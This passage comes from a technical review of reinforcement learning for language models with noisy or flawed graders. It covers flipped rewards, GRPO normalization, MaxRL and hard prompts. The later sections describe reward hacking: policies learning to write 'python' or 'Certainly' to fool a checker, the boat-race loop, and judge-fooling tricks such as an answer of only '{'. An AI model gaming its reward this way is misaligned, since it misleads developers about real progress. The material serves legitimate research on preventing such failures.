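The small loss is surprising if J = 0.2 should cost 25 times as many answers. Another of Lv and colleagues' experiments suggests why it was so small. They stopped checking answers altogether and rewarded 40 common reasoning phrases, such as "we know that", at 0.025 each. The policy peaked at 70.21%, then declined as its reasoning became so long that it ran out of space before giving an answer. Most of the climb from 5% therefore needed no information about correctness. Lv and colleagues conclude that the policy had learned to reason before reinforcement learning began and only had to adopt the right patterns. On that reading, correctness was worth at most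 the last five or six points, and the run with 40% flips gained about a third of them. (Peak scores are a rough measure, so the fraction is only indicative.)

Policies without such latent ability seem to tolerate fewer reward errors. According to Gupta and Joshi, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the same study when 30% of rewards were flipped, although J was still 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning at that value. Lv and colleagues attribute Llama's poor tolerance to weaker reasoning, and Llama also did worse than Qwen when rewards were correct.

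They also tested real reward models on open-ended requests, where the errors are not random. By stopping one reward model's training at different points, they got versions with pairwise accuracies of 85%, 75% and 65%. GPT-4o then compared the resulting policies' answers to 200 requests. The policy trained with the 85% version beat the one trained with the 75% version by a net 4% of comparisons, and the one trained with the 65% version by about 25%. The 65% version's scores also had only about a third of the variance of the 85% version's, so accuracy may not be the only cause of the larger gap.

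### Flipping rewards by group and by answer

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, compared different kinds of flips. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 374 short Python problems from the MBPP benchmark, using groups of 16 answers and no KL penalty. Each answer's reward was the share of its three tests that it passed. In the main experiment, each time a problem came up, they chose at random whether to invert the test results for the whole group. They then measured the average share of tests passed on 90 other problems, with no flips.

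| Groups flipped | J | Average late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0.890 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.884 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.870 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.806 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.355 |

Each row averages four runs. The differences at 20% and 30% could be due to chance, but the 95% interval for the 20% setting includes a loss of up to 2.9 points. At 40%, the probability of solving a problem in one attempt fell from 0.814 to 0.756, while the probability of solving it at least once in 16 attempts stayed at 0.894. Slower learning should produce this pattern, because the policy could still generate correct programs but had shifted less probability towards them.

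Inverting the rewards of a whole group reverses every advantage in it, so if a fraction f of groups is inverted, the average advantage is (1 − 2f) times the clean one, even after dividing by the standard deviation. Each inversion also affected only one visit to a problem. At 48 problems per step, the policy trained on each problem about 33 times, so the other visits usually outweighed a misleading reward on one. A checker with a broken test for a problem would give the same misleading reward on all 33 visits.

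In the 50% runs, the policy's score rose from 0.487 before training to an average of 0.599 at the runs' best checkpoints, but the average later fell well below the starting score. The final scores had a standard deviation of 0.339 across the four runs. The early gain plausibly came from learning to format answers, because answers without a proper code block always received −0.25, and Plesner and colleagues left that penalty unflipped. Some policies, however, improve even on purely random rewards for other reasons. On the later collapse, Plesner and colleagues note that the optimizer, Adam, rescales updates according to their recent size. A weaker signal therefore does not make the policy's parameters move correspondingly less, and at J = 0 much of the movement can be random.

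Flips by answer did more harm than flips by group. With 10% flips, Qwen3-8B's best score was 0.891 when whole groups flipped together, 0.864 when each answer flipped separately and 0.854 when each test result flipped separately. GLM4-9B showed a similar gap. The size of the gap is uncertain because the settings with separate flips had only one or two runs each. Still, the result goes against what Lv and colleagues expected. They had chosen to flip by question because they thought flips by answer would slow training without much affecting the final result.

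A likely reason is the effect on groups in which all the answers are correct, which become common as a policy improves. Such a group should produce no update, and inverting all its rewards together still leaves them equal. But if each of 16 answers has a separate 10% chance of a flip, the chance that at least one correct answer is rejected is 81%. If only one is rejected, its advantage is −3.87, and the update suppresses a correct answer. On average, the updates still favour correct answers, but they are much noisier.

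Plesner and colleagues also varied false acceptances and false rejections separately, but their design could not show which are worse. For each group, one random draw decided whether to turn passes into failures, and another decided whether to turn failures into passes. If only one change was made, every answer got the same reward and the group produced no update. If both were made, the advantages reversed. Swapping the two error rates therefore changes nothing, apart from a negligible effect of the format penalty. In the current version of the paper, they draw no general conclusion about whether a grader's precision (the share of accepted answers that are correct) matters more than its TPR.

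They also replaced the tests with AI judges that predicted whether each test would pass. The policy peaked at 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then declined while the judge's scores kept rising. Both judges accepted over 90% of correct results. Each judge was used in only one run, but the smaller judge's policy ended well below the one trained with 40% random flips, which suggests that the judge's errors were more harmful than random ones.

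### Larger losses with smaller groups

El Mansouri and colleagues found much larger losses. They mainly wanted to test a correction for random errors, but they also trained policies on the uncorrected rewards. They used Dr. GRPO with groups of five, a KL penalty of 0.01 and no clipping. They flipped each answer's reward separately, with slightly more false rejections than false acceptances. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, and MATH contains competition problems. The table gives final accuracy after ten passes through the data.

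| Policy and test | J = 1 | J = 0.7 | J = 0.5 | J = 0.3 | J = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 74.3% | 69.4% | 65.9% | 62.2% | 48.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 65.7% | 59.8% | 53.0% | 50.2% | 35.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH | 48.9% | 39.7% | – | 34.2% | – |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 52.8% | 51.0% | – | 52.6% | – |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 52.2% | 39.5% | – | 24.9% | – |

At J = 0.1, the losses relative to clean training were 26 and 31 points. Without a comparison to the untrained models, it is unclear whether the policies learned anything. The MATH results follow no clear pattern. At J = 0.3, Qwen3-4B lost 27 points and Llama-3.2-3B almost none. All the runs used the same random seed, so luck may account for some of the differences.

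The KL penalty is unlikely to explain such losses. According to the formula for the resting point, a policy with J = 0.1 and a KL weight of 0.01 should settle close to 100% on any prompt it sometimes solves. Slow learning explains part of the losses. In a separate test with J = 0.3, Llama-3.2-1B was still improving after 50 steps, with 41.8% at that point against 50.2% at the end of the full run.

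The lack of clipping probably also contributed. In the same 50-step test, standard clipping raised accuracy at J = 0.3 from 41.8% to 48.5%, but very tight clipping lowered it to 34.4%. Clipping limits each update, which reduces the damage from a batch of misleading rewards, but very tight clipping also blocks useful updates.

Group size and the unit of flipping have effects in the same direction. A group of five gives a noisier comparison than a group of 16, and flipping rewards by answer adds noise that flipping them by group does not. Lv and colleagues also report peak figures, which hide any later decline, while El Mansouri and colleagues report figures from the end of training. A policy that only needs to bring out an existing skill can do well on a signal too weak to teach it which of two unfamiliar methods is correct. The loss of four points at J = 0.2 on MATH-500 is therefore a poor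 guide to the same grader's effect on prompts that the policy cannot yet solve.

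## Prompts on which almost every sampled answer is wrong

The lower a prompt's pass rate, the less likely an accepted answer is to be correct. The odds that an accepted answer is correct equal the odds before grading multiplied by TPR/FPR. If x is the pass rate,

$$\frac{P(\text{correct}\mid\text{accepted})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{accepted})} = \frac{x}{1-x}\cdot\frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{FPR}}$$

When the grader accepts 55% of correct answers and 45% of wrong ones, its acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by 55/45, or about 1.22. At a pass rate of 5%, the odds rise from 1:19 to 1.22:19, so only about 6% of accepted answers are correct. At a pass rate of 1%, 1.2% of accepted answers are correct.

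Graders with the same J can differ in this ratio. A strict grader that accepts 11% of correct answers and 1% of wrong ones also has J = 0.1, but its ratio is 11, and at a pass rate of 5% about 37% of the answers it accepts are correct. With the 55/45 grader, it took about 220,000 answers from each approach to distinguish one that succeeds 4% of the time from one that succeeds 1% of the time. By the same standard, it takes about 11,000 with the strict grader. For hard prompts, a developer choosing between graders with equal J should therefore prefer the one that accepts fewer wrong answers.

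### Updates from groups with no correct answer

Suppose the pass rate is 1% and the policy samples answers in groups of eight. About 92% of the groups (0.99⁸) contain no correct answer. A perfect grader rejects all eight answers in such a group, so there is no update. The 55/45 grader accepts each wrong answer 45% of the time, so it gives all eight the same verdict in only about 1% of these groups (0.45⁸ + 0.55⁸). The other 99% produce an update.

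With a perfect grader, only the 77 groups out of 1,000 that contain a correct answer produce updates. With the near-chance grader, about 990 groups produce updates, and 913 of those contain no correct answer. Updates from these groups can only favor some wrong answers over others. If the grader's errors are random, the updates favor no kind of wrong answer on average and only add noise, but systematic errors tend to favor the same kind each time, so the updates add up.

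The signal is weak even in the other 77 groups. With a perfect grader, a single correct answer among eight gets an advantage of +2.65. With the 55/45 grader, its advantage averages about +0.19 and is negative 44% of the time, in which case the update makes the group's only correct answer less likely.

Much more accurate graders also often fail to give a lone correct answer the top score. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained a small policy on mathematics with a grader built on a 27-billion-parameter model. Over all the answers in that run, the grader scored a random correct answer above a random wrong one 95.6% of the time. But in groups with one correct answer out of eight, it gave that answer the top score only 59.3% of the time, because the answer had to outscore seven wrong ones to the same problem. Random scoring would put the correct answer first 12.5%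 of the time, and a grader with 55% pairwise accuracy would do so about 16% of the time if its scores for right and wrong answers followed bell curves of equal width.

A near-chance grader also makes a hard prompt look like one of medium difficulty, because it accepts about half the answers to either. This defeats some common safeguards. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards groups in which every answer gets the same reward. Bay and Yearick estimate that this would remove 44% of groups of eight on Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with known pass rates. With the 55/45 grader, it would remove only about 1%, and so keep nearly all the groups with no correct answers. Bay and Yearick also calculate that a group needs 11 answers at a pass rate of 50%, but 69 at 5%, for its average update to reach 95% of its large-group size. A developer who estimated pass rates from the 55/45 grader's verdicts would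 choose about 11 for every prompt.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the squares of a group's advantages add up to the group size unless all the rewards are equal. In a group of eight with one accepted answer, the advantages are +2.65 for that answer and −0.38 for each of the others, and their squares sum to eight. In an evenly split group, each advantage is +1 or −1, and the squares again sum to eight. A group of eight wrong answers, some accepted and some rejected, therefore has the same total as a group in which the policy has found a correct answer.

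With accept-or-reject rewards, omitting GRPO's division by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does, would give uninformative groups even more relative weight. On hard prompts, the 55/45 grader splits groups of wrong answers almost evenly, while a perfect grader's useful groups mostly have a single accepted answer. By Bay and Yearick's formulas, an even split has 1.5 times the weight of a single acceptance under GRPO and 2.3 times under Dr. GRPO.

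Dividing by the standard deviation does more harm when scores are finely graded, as a reward model's are. Suppose a reward model scores eight wrong answers at 0.500, 0.501 and so on up to 0.507. Their advantages run from −1.53 to +1.53, the same as if the scores had been 0, 1 and so on up to 7. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each score as a true value plus random noise. If only correctness matters, all eight wrong answers have the same true value, so their scores differ only by noise, and the division makes that noise as large as a real difference would be. On open-ended requests, where a reward model supplied the scores, dropping the division raised a policy's win rate on the AlpacaEval benchmark from 48.7% to 52.6%. On mathematics with an exact checker, it made little difference.

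*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, bounds the effect of GRPO's division by the standard deviation of a group's rewards. With groups of eight and rewards of 0 or 1, the scaling differs between groups by at most a factor of 1.51. If the reward is instead the share of 40 responders who named an item, the division can magnify a single responder's vote 40 times. The paper calls this a worst case, and one of its models trained well with the same division once the researchers controlled the length of the model's recommendation lists.

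### Correct answers the policy never samples

Each update is a weighted sum over the answers the policy has just written. It raises the probability of some and lowers that of others, but it has no term for an answer outside the group. In a simple model where every possible answer has its own adjustable score, the advantages sum to zero, so the score of an unsampled answer does not change. Rad and colleagues find the same limit in their equation for the total probability of wrong answers. If that probability starts at exactly 100%, it stays there, however good the grader is. They conclude that this kind of training can shift probability between approaches the policy already has but cannot reliably add new ones.

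A real language model gives every answer at least a tiny probability, and training on one prompt changes its answers to others, so it can still learn to solve prompts on which almost every sampled answer is wrong. In practice, this depends on how many answers a developer can sample. *POPE* (2026) calls a problem hard only if even a large number of attempts almost never contains a success. At a pass rate of 0.1%, about one in 125 groups of eight answers contains a correct one, on average. Until that group appears, training with a perfect grader produces no updates on that prompt, while training with the 55/45 grader produces more than 120 updates based on wrong answers. Those random updates can push such a low pass rate to practically zero before the model samples a correct answer. Developers can get a correct answer sooner by supplying the start of a correct solution. Mixing in easier problems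 can hurt, because according to *POPE* the policy may keep getting more reliable on the easy problems while it stops learning on the hard ones.

### Objectives that favour rare successes

Some newer methods give more weight to rare successes. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduced MaxRL, which is designed to raise the logarithm of the pass rate instead of the pass rate itself. Going from 1% to 2% then counts as much as going from 50% to 100%. This takes only a small change to the algorithm. MaxRL subtracts the group's mean reward m from each answer's reward, then divides the result by m instead of by the standard deviation.

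$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{m}$$

MaxRL gives a lone accepted answer in a group of 16 an advantage of +15, compared with +3.87 in GRPO and +0.94 in Dr. GRPO. If that answer is correct, the extra weight is useful on a hard prompt. With exact checkers, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on all four main mathematics benchmarks for two Qwen3 models. But if the only accepted answer is wrong, MaxRL gives that answer the largest advantage it can.

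Even a fairly accurate grader will often make such mistakes on hard prompts. If it accepts 1% of wrong answers, then in 15% of groups of 16 wrong answers it will accept at least one. If it accepts 10%, that share rises to 81%. A near-chance grader instead accepts about seven of the 16, so each accepted answer gets an advantage of only about +1.3. MaxRL then loses its emphasis on hard prompts, because it adjusts to the acceptance rate, which is about the same on every prompt.

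The only direct evidence here on MaxRL with reward errors is a Stanford course project, Budianu and Bejar's *MaxRL with Imperfect Reward Signals on Countdown*. The students trained a half-billion-parameter model on an arithmetic puzzle for 50 steps and flipped 10% of the rewards at random, which left J at 0.8. First-attempt accuracy was 29.8%, compared with 51.3% with correct rewards. The share of puzzles solved at least once in 32 attempts fell only from 78.0% to 74.0%, so the policy could usually still find a correct answer but was much less likely to give it first. First-attempt accuracy recovered to 41.9% when the students gave less weight, early in training, to groups with few accepted answers, which fits the explanation that lone false acceptances caused much of the drop. However, each figure comes from a single run, and the students did not train any other method with flipped rewards.

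The students compared MaxRL with a method that subtracts a baseline but does no division, equivalent to Dr. GRPO up to a constant, in a small simulation with 48 prompts and 12 possible answers to each. Flipping 20% of rewards cut MaxRL's accuracy from 66.5% to 25.3% and the other method's from 89.1% to 69.6%. On the hard prompts alone, MaxRL dropped from 51.4% to 7.1%. The students also replayed real answers to the puzzle through MaxRL's formula without training on them. Wrongly accepted answers received 4.5% of the total weight with 1% of rewards flipped, and 30.8% with 10% flipped.

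### Training only on hard problems

Agnihotri and Kapoor tested training on hard problems alone. Their policy, Qwen3-1.7B, first attempted each of 5,584 competition-style problems eight times. It failed all eight attempts on 823 problems and succeeded at most three times on 1,758. They then trained three copies of the policy on those 1,758 problems for 50 steps, changing only the reward.

The first copy's rewards came from an answer key. The second copy's came from the 27-billion-parameter grader, which had no access to the key. This reward combined the estimated probability that the final answer was correct with partial credit for the share of the solution before the first error. The third copy got full reward for answers that matched the key and the grader's partial credit for the rest. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 and on its hardest level.

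| Reward | MATH-500 | Hardest level |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 72.2% | 44.8% |
| Answer key | 75.3% | 50.6% |
| Grader alone | 74.1% | 48.9% |
| Answer key plus partial credit | 75.7% | 52.1% |

The policy trained by the grader alone improved by 1.9 points but finished 1.2 points behind the one trained on the key. The 95% interval for that gap is −2.9 to +0.5 points, so the gap could be due to chance. Agnihotri and Kapoor nevertheless call it "a real shortfall", partly because the grader-trained policy was also less accurate on the training problems over the last ten steps, at 19.6% against 23.0%. On the full training set, the two kinds of reward had produced nearly equal policies, at 76.8% and 76.9%.

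They attribute the shortfall to the grader's overconfidence. On the hard problems, it assigned answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were. They had calibrated it on answers to problems of mixed difficulty and propose recalibrating it on about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems.

Overconfidence can't be the whole explanation, because subtracting the group's mean cancels any overrating that the grader applies equally to all the answers to a prompt. The gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers matters more. Correct answers received an average reward of 0.73 and wrong ones 0.41, a gap of 0.32, compared with a gap of 1 under the answer key. The training did not divide by the standard deviation, so the average push towards correct answers was roughly a third as strong. The timing also fits slow learning. After 25 steps, when the policy trained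 on the key had already reached 75.0%, this policy was still at its starting level, and its training accuracy was still rising when the run ended.

The contrast with the full training set is also weaker than it looks, because the near-equal scores there came after 100 steps. At 50 steps on the full set, the policy trained on the grader's rewards scored 73.9% and the one trained on the key's rewards scored 74.4%, but a second evaluation of the grader's policy gave 74.85%. With one run per reward and that much noise in the evaluation, the experiment can't establish that hard problems caused the shortfall. Agnihotri and Kapoor also didn't train with random rewards on the hard set, so it's unclear how much of the 1.9-point gain there needed an informative grader. On the full set, random rewards added 0.65 points.

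This grader also did much better than chance. With a cutoff of 0.5, it accepted 65% of correct answers and 9% to 10% of wrong ones on the hard problems, which gives a J of about 0.55. A grader with J = 0.1 would give a much weaker signal on the same problems.

Ranking wrong answers added little to the third policy's accuracy, even though the ranking was informative. In 42% to 51% of its groups, all eight answers were wrong, so the answer key alone would have produced no update. To check the partial credit, Agnihotri and Kapoor had the untrained policy restart 800 failed solutions just before and just after the step that the grader had marked as the first error. The policy reached the right answer 13.3% of the time when restarted before that step and 6.9% when restarted after it. Around randomly chosen steps, the rates were 9.1% and 9.7%. The grader was therefore finding real errors, but the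 extra updates raised MATH-500 accuracy by only 0.4 points over the key alone, well within the noise. In a similar design, Gupta and Joshi use a step-by-step grader only when every answer in a group fails. This avoided the reward hacking that occurred when that grader supplied the whole reward.

Training on hard problems can harm a model even when answers are checked exactly. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers sorted problems by how often a model solved them in eight attempts, then trained on each group separately. Medium problems helped most and hard ones least, and training on easy and medium problems together beat training on the full set. The researchers also trained on one problem at a time, using ten from each group. Some of the hard problems improved accuracy on other problems, but many sharply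 reduced it, in some cases to below the starting level.

The harmful ones often rewarded a correct answer that the model had reached by accident. On one geometry problem, the model wrote only the final answer, 40, and the checker accepted it. If the aim is sound reasoning, that was a false acceptance, and because the model almost never solved the problem, there were few properly reasoned solutions to outweigh it. In these experiments, a hard problem was one the model had failed in all eight attempts, whereas more than half of Agnihotri and Kapoor's 1,758 problems had been solved at least once in eight attempts. That may be why training on only their hard problems, with an answer key, still raised accuracy by three points.

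## When the grader prefers plausible wrong answers

Systematic grading errors can make the policy worse, not just slow its training. This can happen when a grader accepts one kind of wrong answer more often than it accepts correct answers, even if the grader is better than chance on average.

### An example with three kinds of answer

Suppose a policy's answers to a hard prompt fall into three kinds. The last column shows how often the grader ranks a correct answer above a wrong answer of that kind, counting each tie as one half.

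| Kind of answer | Share of answers | Accepted | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5% | 60% | – |
| Plausible but wrong | 35% | 70% | 45% |
| Plainly wrong | 60% | 30% | 65% |

The grader accepts (0.35 × 0.70 + 0.60 × 0.30)/0.95, or 44.7%, of the wrong answers, so its J is about +0.15 and its overall pairwise accuracy is about 58%. This accuracy is above chance only because the grader can often tell correct answers from plainly wrong ones; it does worse than chance when the wrong answers are plausible.

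*Replicator dynamics*, a model from evolutionary biology, gives a rough picture of what training does with these scores. Each kind's share x_k grows or shrinks according to how far its acceptance rate a_k lies above or below the current average ā:

$$\frac{dx_k}{dt} = x_k\,(a_k - \bar a), \qquad\text{so}\qquad x_k(t) \propto x_k(0)\,e^{a_k t}$$

This is a simplification of GRPO. It leaves out sampling noise, the division by the standard deviation and the effect of one prompt on another. With time in arbitrary units, the example develops as follows:

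| Time | Correct | Plausible but wrong | Plainly wrong | Accepted overall | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 35.0% | 60.0% | 45.5% | +0.15 |
| 2 | 6.2% | 53.0% | 40.8% | 53.1% | +0.07 |
| 4.1 | 6.6% | 70.0% | 23.3% | 60.0% | 0 |
| 8 | 5.7% | 88.2% | 6.2% | 67.0% | −0.07 |
| 20 | 1.9% | 98.0% | 0.1% | 69.8% | −0.10 |

At first, the grader accepts both correct answers and plausible wrong answers more often than the average of 45.5%, so both become more common and plainly wrong answers become rarer. Plausible wrong answers increase faster and push the average up. Once the average passes 60%, correct answers are accepted less often than average and start to disappear. The average reward rises the whole time, so a developer who watched only the reward would think the model was steadily improving.

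The growth rate of the correct share is x(1 − x)J, so in this model the sign of J still determines whether that share rises or falls at any moment. Rad and colleagues assumed the same false-positive rate for all wrong answers, so in their model a shift from one kind of wrong answer to another could not change J. In the example, the kind of answer with the highest acceptance rate eventually takes over, however rare it is at the start and whatever the starting policy's average J.

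GRPO may do worse than this simple model. Rad and colleagues derived a fuller equation for GRPO, in which the push on each kind of answer also depends on its current share, because the policy gets more updates from answers it writes more often. Plausible answers start out seven times as common as correct ones. With the same numbers, the correct share peaks at only about 5.3% and begins to fall while J is still about +0.09.

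A KL penalty stops the policy partway along the path in the table. If training uses the raw rewards, a penalty of weight β stops the policy at the replicator solution for time 1/β. The weight of 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* corresponds to time 25, when only 1.2% of answers are correct. The best weight, about 0.24, would stop the policy at its peak accuracy of 6.6%.

A wrong answer can also do harm without outscoring the correct one. If the grader accepted plausible answers only 55% of the time, correct answers would eventually win, but they would need about 39 units of time just to catch up with the plausible ones. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves a stronger result for a simplified policy trained on a single prompt. If a mediocre answer starts out more likely than the best one and its reward is above average, the policy can first concentrate on the mediocre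 answer and stall there. The delay grows without limit as the best answer's starting probability shrinks.

Shang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two formatting constraints at once. When the model already satisfied one constraint much more often than the other, giving half credit for each could lead it to learn only the easier one, while rewarding only answers that satisfied both could teach it both. This suggests that a grader that scores mediocre answers too low can speed up learning.

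### Earlier theory of corrupted rewards

Researchers studied this problem before anyone applied reinforcement learning to language models in this way. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) makes a similar distinction between noisy rewards and corrupted ones, which consistently differ from the true reward in certain situations. In one of its examples, an agent in a boat-racing game learned to score highly by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets without ever finishing the race, and repeating the circuit does not correct the score.

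There is a proof that no method can learn reliably from corrupted rewards in general without some assumption about the errors. For every world with some true reward, there is a mirror world in which good and bad situations trade places, but the corruption makes the observed rewards the same. An agent therefore behaves the same way in both worlds, and whatever it gains in one it loses in the other.

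Even when errors are rare, an agent that maximizes reward can do almost as badly as possible. Everitt and colleagues constructed environments where this happens with at most two corrupted states. With 100 states, the agent's average loss is 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward can do just as badly, because it has no way to find out which states are corrupted.

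In a simulation on a 25-tile grid, one tile gave a true reward of 0.9, and another displayed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, averaged 0.92 in displayed reward but only 0.009 in true reward. The displayed reward was wrong on only one tile, and the agent spent nearly all its time there. A more cautious agent, which picked at random among high-scoring tiles, averaged up to 0.38 in true reward.

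Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define this kind of failure in *Correlated Proxies*. A reward is a proxy if it correlates with the true reward over a starting policy's behavior. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under that starting policy. The grader in the three-answer example is a proxy, with a correlation of about 0.07. Its J turns negative at time 4.1, but by this definition hacking begins only around time 9.6, when the share of correct answers drops below its original 5%.

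### Injected errors in an arithmetic task

Egashira and colleagues tested systematic grading errors on sums of three to six terms, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, whose answers they could check exactly. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps, with 64 new problems per step and four answers per problem. Before each run, they added one kind of error to an otherwise perfect checker. The table gives first-attempt accuracy on 500 fresh problems.

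| Checker | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers with a certain formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts answers within 100% of the right value | 66.9% | 50.8% |
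| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

They sort the results into delay, plateau and collapse. Random errors delayed learning. Rejecting a common format also delayed it, and the policy learned to avoid that format. When the grader accepted near misses or the word "Certainly", accuracy rose and then reached a plateau well below the clean run. Accepting "python" produced a collapse. The same pattern appeared with three random seeds and, in shorter runs, with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

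The plateaus occurred because, with near misses, the false-positive rate rose almost to 100% by about step 50. Nearly every answer then got the same reward, so the groups no longer produced useful updates. Some of the earlier gain may not be new skill. The untrained Qwen model solved 53.3% of the problems when Egashira and colleagues only lowered the sampling temperature, which makes the model pick likely words more often.

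The collapse is harder to explain with J. The "python" checker still accepted every correct answer, so its true-positive rate was 100% and its J could never drop below zero. Its false-positive rate was very low at the start, so J began close to 1, yet the policy ended up far worse than before training.

The likely reason is that training reinforces ways of answering. Every step used new problems, so the policy could not memorize correct answers. Writing Python-like code earned a reward on every problem and was easier to learn than accurate decimal arithmetic. The policy could not run the code, so it made up the output. For the sum above, which equals 79.637, it once answered about −33.05. But with "Certainly", the policy put the word at the start of an otherwise normal solution and could still get the sum right.

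With 16 attempts per problem, the Qwen policy trained with "Certainly" could still find at least one correct answer on 90.0% of the problems, close to the clean run's 91.0%, while the policy trained with "python" did so on 4.0%.

### Conditional advantage and initial frequency

Egashira and colleagues use *conditional advantage* to measure whether a behavior goes with correct answers. They compute each answer's advantage from its true reward, then average over the answers that contain the trigger, meaning the feature that makes the checker err:

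$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{i \in S_t} A_i^*$$

Here S_t is the set of answers containing trigger t, and A*_i is the advantage answer i would get from a perfect grader. In a group of four answers with one correct, the true advantages are +1.73 for the correct answer and −0.58 for each of the others. The trigger's conditional advantage is +0.58 if it appears in the correct answer and one wrong answer, and −0.58 if it appears only in wrong answers.

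To see whether this number predicts the outcome, they collected 9,216 answers from the untrained OLMo model and looked for three-word phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of them. They picked 29 phrases with a positive conditional advantage and 22 with a negative one. They then trained a separate policy for each phrase, with a checker that accepted any answer containing it. Four of the runs show the main pattern:

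| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage tended to lead to a plateau, whether common or rare. Training on correct answers makes these phrases more frequent, and the checker's error then removes the incentive to improve further. Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. The policy rewarded for "reason step by" learned to repeat its instructions, which contained that phrase, and never gave an answer. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear before training could amplify them, because the true part of the reward discouraged them.

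The runs show a tendency across phrases but do not give a threshold that a developer could apply to another task. Each phrase had a single run, and 18 of the 51 runs ended early, partly because collapsing policies wrote very long answers. Even "rare" here means about one answer in twenty.

Conditional advantage also doesn't measure the direction in which an error pushes the policy. In another test, Egashira and colleagues cut the near-miss zone in half, so that the checker accepted wrong answers only above the right value, or only below it. This checker accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but it trained worse policies than the symmetric one, especially with OLMo. A benchmark that counted the checker's errors on the starting policy's answers would therefore have favored the more harmful checker. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the one-sided zone pushes the policy to over- or underestimate.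 Suppose the right answer is 100. If the checker accepts anything from 90 to 110, a policy with unreliable arithmetic does best by aiming at 100. If it accepts only 100 to 110, the safest target is 105, which is wrong.

The starting policy also matters. Accepting near misses made an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model collapse at every tolerance except the smallest. This model could already produce nearly correct answers, so rewarding them probably put little pressure on it to improve. The "python" error, which ruined both base models, did not affect this model because it never wrote the word during training.

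### Exploitable and unexploitable errors

Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false acceptance *exploitable* if the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. The three-answer example adds the condition that the triggering answers must earn at least about as much reward as correct ones, or be common enough to delay the policy's improvement for a long time. Whether the policy then stalls or gets worse depends on whether it can still answer correctly while producing the trigger.

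Another test by Egashira and colleagues supports the condition on the reward. They made the "python" error occur only some of the time, while the checker still accepted every correct answer. When the error occurred 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not end in collapse. The Qwen policy began to collapse, then recovered after about 100 steps and reached mediocre performance. When the error occurred 50% of the time, the policy did not exploit it, and training went nearly as well as with a perfect checker.

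**Errors the policy rarely triggers.** A false acceptance has little effect if the policy hardly ever produces the answers that trigger it. Shang and colleagues proved this for their simplified policy over a limited period of training. They also classed errors as harmless if the wrong answer's score stays below the starting average. In practice, some errors are easier to trigger than others. Egashira and colleagues tried a checker that accepted any answer within a certain length range. The policies mostly failed to produce answers of that length reliably, and the error only delayed learning. Wide ranges, and ranges near the policy's usual length, were easier to hit and led to something closer to a plateau.

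Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether a policy finds the tricks that fool real AI judges. Such judges sometimes accept an answer that consists only of "{" or "Thought process:", even when they have a reference answer. The researchers listed 14 kinds of tricks, but their starting policy, a small Qwen model, used them in only 19 of 174,760 answers. When they trained it against a vulnerable judge, it did not discover any of them within 300 steps.

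They then planted the tricks by fine-tuning the policy on examples that contained them, and trained it again. To predict which trick the policy would exploit first, they had multiplied how often it used each trick by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 runs where the policy came to exploit a trick, the first one it exploited had the highest product. That trick was also the one the judge accepted most often in only six of those runs. The tricks made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, which is a large share, but the prediction also held in six runs where two tricks made up less than 4%.

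The policy exploited the judges only on hard prompts, which it had solved once or twice in eight attempts before training. On easy prompts, an accepted trick shares its group with many accepted correct answers, so it gets a smaller advantage. Judges that were accurate on the policy's normal answers could still be exploited. Their balanced accuracy on those answers was between 0.93 and 0.99, and of two closely related judges, the policy exploited the more accurate one in all three of its runs on hard prompts and the other in one run.

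In several runs, another trick, which the judge accepted more often, later replaced the first. Replicator dynamics would produce the same sequence, because once the first trick makes up most of a group, the average acceptance rate is close to that trick's own, and only a trick the judge accepts even more often can still become more common. An error that the model does not produce early in training may therefore matter later.

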